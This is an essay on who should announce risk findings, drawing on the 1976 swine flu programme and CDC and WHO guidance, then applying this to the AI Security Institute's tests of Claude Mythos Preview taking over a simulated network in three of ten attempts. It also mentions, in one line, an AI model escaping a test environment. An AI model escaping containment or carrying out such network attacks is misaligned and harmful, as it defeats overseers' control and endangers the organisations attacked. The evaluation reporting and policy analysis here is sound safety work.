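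It is unclear what would happen to a company that refused to comply. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing in the early announcements that gave the Force a role in enforcing the accord. If companies comply, federal officials could learn about the next escape from a test environment before outsiders do. The Force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, so they may be able to decide how much of this the public learns.

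## How should a finding about AI risk be announced?

Companies, evaluators and officials usually learn what a new AI model can do before the public does, so someone has to decide who announces it. The swine flu, smallpox and reactor cases suggest dividing the job as follows.

1. The people closest to the evidence report the finding.
2. Elected officials announce the policy decision and present it as their own choice.
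3. Both say what they do not know and what evidence would make them change course.
4. Experts who disagree can say so where the public can hear them.
5. Before an agency puts its name to a warning or a programme, it counts possible damage to its long-term reputation as one of the costs.

Experiments on admitting uncertainty support part of this proposal. The evidence for the rest is mostly a few famous cases, whose participants drew different lessons from them.

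### The proposal in detail

A laboratory that finds a new virus can best explain how it did so and how it might be wrong, but it should not estimate the danger alone. Neustadt and Fineberg thought that panels of specialists who know one another well tend towards "group think" and over-selling. They wanted competent outside scientists to check the reasoning before a health secretary relied on it.

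It is hard to get experts to say what would change their minds. In January 1978 Califano's influenza advisers had a list of specific questions to answer. Their chairman organised his report around the list, but nobody at the meeting made the members go through it one question at a time. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that the members may have preferred not to, because an expert who expects a mild pandemic and one who fears an unlikely but severe one can both vote for vaccination as long as nobody asks for their reasons. Without those reasons, officials don't know which new evidence should change the plan.

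A public trigger, such as the second outbreak that Neustadt and Fineberg suggested for swine flu, avoids this problem. Officials in sceptical states later claimed they could have planned and carried out vaccination within two months if swine flu had returned and vaccine had been available. That might have been too slow, but with a trigger Ford could at least have explained why the injections had not started.

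Leaks do less damage when experts' disagreements are already public. Neustadt and Fineberg thought Sencer invited leaks by claiming more agreement than his experts had freely given, because television producers value controversy.

Damage to an agency's reputation is easy to overlook because its effects come later. Neustadt and Fineberg complain that Sencer and his superiors focused on the short-term worst case, when the likely outcome was side effects, lawsuits and no pandemic. As an invented example, suppose an agency expects one deadly epidemic in the next twenty years, and its warning would save 30,000 lives if 60% of people followed it. If an overstated warning today reduces that share to 50%, and the number of lives saved falls in proportion, the later warning will save 5,000 fewer lives.

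An agency could use this argument as an excuse for keeping quiet. Sencer and Millar insist that public health leaders must have the personal courage to take risks on the public's behalf. But an agency that states its uncertainty honestly when it issues a warning risks much less of its reputation than one that overstates the warning. An agency concerned about its reputation therefore usually has reason to give a precise warning rather than stay silent.

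### What CDC and WHO advise

Official guidance on emergencies supports much of this proposal. The CDC's training manual *Crisis and Emergency Risk Communication* (2012) advises spokespeople to acknowledge uncertainty, avoid over-reassuring people and explain how officials are trying to learn more. It also tells them not to answer questions outside their organisation's responsibility, which fits a division of roles between scientists and ministers. The World Health Organization's *Communicating risk in public health emergencies* strongly recommends that authorities tell the public explicitly what they know and do not know. Explaining how an agency will learn more is useful, but it is a weaker commitment than saying which result would end a programme.

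WHO (2005) recommended announcing outbreaks early, while warning people that the first information may change. If officials delay, others may answer the public's questions first. In *Crisis & Emergency Risk Communication*, a handbook for political and public health leaders, Reynolds admits that the CDC took three weeks after the attacks of September 2001 to advise people not to buy gas masks. By then, army surplus shops had sold out.

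The guidance fits the proposal least well on dissent. CDC advises spokespeople to "present a unified message" and avoid criticising other agencies, and WHO recommends consistent messages from different sources. Reynolds lists mixed messages from experts first among communication failures. When floods threatened water supplies in the American Midwest in the 1990s, several organisations issued different instructions for boiling water, and a mother mixing cereal for her baby had no way to tell which to follow.

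People need a single instruction, but the estimates behind it can differ. Officials can agree on how long to boil water while their scientists disagree publicly about how many people would otherwise fall ill. WHO's 2005 advice allows for something like this by suggesting that prominent critics watch decisions or even take part in them, because this "reduces the need for trust and increases trust".

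WHO's later reviewers rated the evidence for consistent messages and the evidence for disclosing uncertainty as both "moderate" quality, so the ratings can't settle which recommendation should take priority when experts disagree. Guo and colleagues' meta-analysis found no average loss of credibility when experts disagreed. This is a reason to let them disagree about estimates, but it isn't evidence that people can cope with conflicting instructions.

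Neither CDC nor WHO advises politicians against speaking publicly. Reynolds cites surveys about a possible biological attack in which people most trusted their local health department, doctor or hospital, but also had considerable trust in their governor. WHO wanted senior managers, and ideally political leaders, to agree on a spokesperson before any crisis.

WHO's aim also differs from the proposal's. In 2005 it described building, maintaining or restoring trust as the overriding goal of outbreak communication, a phrase that reappears in WHO's *Communicating uncertainty in health emergencies*. An agency with that goal might admit doubt only when that would increase trust, but under the proposal it would do so whenever it was uncertain.

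### Who can ask a whole country to act?

Ford thought mass vaccination needed the White House's authority, and he would probably have objected that scientists have no authority to ask a whole country to do anything.

Neustadt and Fineberg criticise Ford's announcement, but they take this principle seriously. Politicians are responsible for balancing the short run against the long run, and they can claim the legitimacy of an election. Experts get their authority from training and consultation. Neustadt and Fineberg see no formal way to reconcile these two kinds of authority. Soldiers accept the president as commander-in-chief, but doctors have no such rule. An official in Sencer's position therefore has to accept that "the politicians may be boobs but it is they who were elected".

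The objection is right about policy decisions. At the rates the CDC later estimated, vaccinating 200 million people would have caused about 1,900 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome and 100 deaths. Someone voters can remove from office should decide whether to accept a risk like that for protection against a pandemic that may never come.

But a president does not learn how influenza spreads by winning an election. Ford's reasoning supports having a president ask people to get vaccinated, but not having a president tell them how likely an epidemic is.

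Under the proposal, scientists would have held their own briefing in March 1976 and reported the advisers' private estimates and Alexander's case for storing the vaccine. Ford would then have announced his decision. He could have said that he would rather waste $135 million than be caught without vaccine, and that injections would start only after a second outbreak. Americans who disliked Ford could have rejected his plan without having to doubt the CDC's laboratory.

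Having scientists announce the finding and the president announce the policy might not have worked. Reporters could have merged the two announcements into one story, and the pandemic experiments cannot show whether audiences would have kept them apart, because each message was attributed to only one person or group. Dividing the roles would also do little to win support for the policy, which a president's opponents may dislike however well scientists explain the evidence.

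Scientists could also use their announcement to pressure a politician into a particular decision. If a laboratory announces that a deadly virus has returned, the president may soon have little choice about how to respond. Scientists who report a finding without recommending a response, unlike Sencer in his memo, leave politicians more options. They could also give politicians a day or two's notice, but no power to change the text.

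The assessment of a risk and the decision about how to manage it can be discussed together even if they are announced separately. Sencer and Millar describe assessing and managing a risk as different functions that must be brought together by policymakers who understand both. They think this should happen in a quieter setting than a large meeting in the Cabinet Room.

AI safety cases already combine estimating a risk with deciding whether it is acceptable. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines the claim that releasing a model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". An engineer can estimate the risk, but calling it acceptable is a judgement about how much danger other people should bear. A company that makes this claim about its own product is making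 a decision that, on Ford's argument, belongs to elected officials.

### What changes when the danger is an AI model

The people closest to the evidence about an AI model usually work for the company that sells it. In 1976 New Jersey's laboratory could send its samples to the CDC, but an outside evaluator needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased AI model. *That Mythos moment*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, describes how the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) got early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at a time when governments wanted independent verification. The best person to report a finding about AI is someone who ran the test and has no financial stake in the result. The developer should still report what outsiders cannot see, such as failures during training.

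No AI agency has the standing that the CDC had in 1976. AISI has tested models' hacking skills only since 2023. Its early announcements may affect public trust more than an established agency's would, because people who have no opinion of an agency learn a lot about it from the first few things it gets right or wrong.

In 1976, the influenza advisers disagreed about what to do, but they mostly agreed about what the disease was and how to detect it. AI experts disagree about more basic questions, such as whether a model that passes a test could do the same thing in the real world, and whether its developers could control the model.

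Neustadt and Fineberg thought influenza was a "slippery" disease. The virus keeps changing, the vaccine's protection fades, and many people use "flu" for stomach upsets that influenza viruses don't cause. They argued that selling a flu programme as though it were a polio programme put the government's credibility at extreme risk. AI is at least as slippery, because developers change their models every few months and people use "AI" for everything from a chatbot to an agent that breaks into computers.

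When experts disagree this much, a single range for the overall danger may not show why. It would help to ask them separately whether the model can carry out an attack, whether criminals will get hold of it, whether existing defences will stop it, and how much harm would follow. Two experts with very different overall estimates may disagree on only one of these questions.

Barrett and colleagues show how quickly small doubts add up when someone argues that a model is safe. They studied a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks, in which seven claims all had to be true. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each claim. With 95% confidence in each, their confidence in the conclusion would have been only about 70%. The calculation assumes that the claims are independent, and a differently built argument might do better. But a developer who reassures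 the public has to rule out many routes to harm, whereas an evaluator needs only one successful demonstration to show that a model can do something.

Test results may also go out of date within weeks. AISI published a score for Mythos in April 2026, and by mid-May a newer version of the same model had doubled it. An announcement should give the model's version, the date of the test and the date of the next test. A minister should also tie any new rule to what a model can do, because a rule about a named model won't cover a rival that catches up.

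Finally, a warning about an AI model can help sell it, unlike a warning about a virus. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, mentions Anthropic's claim that Mythos is too powerful for general release, the kind of warning that Altman attacked as marketing. An evaluator cannot prevent an accurate finding from attracting customers, but it can refuse to provide quotations for a product launch and can describe the limits of its test as prominently as the result.

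### Three successes in ten attempts

The April score came from a simulated company network called The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

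Ten attempts are too few to show how often Mythos would succeed, even on this network. The exact 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 6.7% to 65.2%. If the true rate were below that range, Mythos would succeed three or more times in ten less than 2.5% of the time. If the true rate were above it, three or fewer successes would be just as unlikely. The calculation assumes that every attempt had the same chance of success and did not affect the others. The interval reflects chance variation in the results but does not account for differences between the simulation and a real network.

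For some purposes, the width of this interval hardly matters. A single success shows that the model can complete the attack, and an attacker who can keep trying needs only one. In ten attempts, the attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once if the success rate were 7%, and a 97% chance if it were 30%.

On a real network, however, one failed attempt might alert the security staff. AISI's simulation had no active defenders, lacked security tools that companies often use, and did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI had also given Mythos access to the network and told it to attack. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access, but that nobody could say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones.

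The test may also have underestimated Mythos. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and performance was still improving at that limit. Mythos failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focused on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about how well it could attack the industrial ones.

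In May, AISI reported that the newer version had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. That improvement could easily be luck, because a standard test for small samples shows that a gap at least this large would occur about 37% of the time if the two versions were equally good. The new version also completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, which is better evidence of progress because no model had completed it before.

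Headlines about the April result gave different impressions. Computing's was *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, although the word "unprecedented" does not appear in AISI's post. Help Net Security's headline, *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, mentioned the limits too. AISI did not write the headlines, but it could have made the more cautious version easier to write by mentioning the lack of defenders in the same sentence as the score.

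### What each speaker should say

The table outlines how AISI, Anthropic and a British minister could have divided the April announcement.

| Speaker | What they should say | What they should leave to others |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | It tested this version on this date. The model took over an undefended network in three of ten attempts, after AISI gave it access. The true rate on this network could be anywhere from one in fifteen to two in three. Anthropic supplied the model on these terms, and AISI will test again by a stated date. | Whether Anthropic should sell the model, and whether the government should restrict it |
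| Anthropic | Its own tests found these abilities and these failures. These customers can use the model, with these safeguards. The company earns money from them, and it would withdraw access if it saw this kind of misuse. | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable to the public, and what AISI's result means for the country |
| Minister | The government has decided to pay for better security in hospitals, for example. This will cost a stated amount, and it may turn out to be unnecessary. The minister thinks it worthwhile anyway, and would expand or end it if stated evidence appeared. | Explanations of the test, estimates of the danger, and any claim that the science left no choice |

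None of these speakers alone can say how likely a serious attack on British organisations is, because that also depends on how well those organisations protect themselves. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government body AISI refers readers to for security advice, probably knows more about that protection. AISI and the Centre could publish a joint estimate that gives a range and explains why any experts disagree with it.

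AISI's actual post was close to the evaluator's part of this outline. AISI explained the main limits of the test and did not say whether Anthropic should release the model. It also advised organisations to install security updates, control access and keep good logs. CDC and WHO recommend giving people practical steps like these, but such steps are hard to find for many other AI risks.

The post gave no margin of error for the three successes in ten. WHO advises against explaining risks in technical terms, but the post could have given the range as "one in fifteen to two in three", which readers can understand without statistical training.

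AISI is independent of Anthropic but not of the government. If a minister could delay or rewrite its findings, AISI would be in much the same position as the CDC during the smallpox programme. AISI may sometimes have to withhold details that would help attackers or reveal intelligence, and it should say when it has done so. WHO's 2005 guidelines suggest that the public usually tolerates such limits if officials announce and can justify them.

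The minister also needs a preset trigger for changing policy, something Ford lacked. AISI plans to test models on defended networks with active monitoring, and the minister could promise stricter rules if any model took over one of them. Relaxing the rules should require much more evidence, because a few failures don't rule out a substantial success rate. If a model failed all ten attempts, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would still be 31%. It would have to fail 72 times in a row to bring that limit down to 5%.

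If the speakers had agreed on these roles in advance, the May results would have needed only a short update. AISI would have published the new scores, and the minister would have said whether they met the condition for stricter rules. The scores would not have met it, because neither network the new version took over had defenders.
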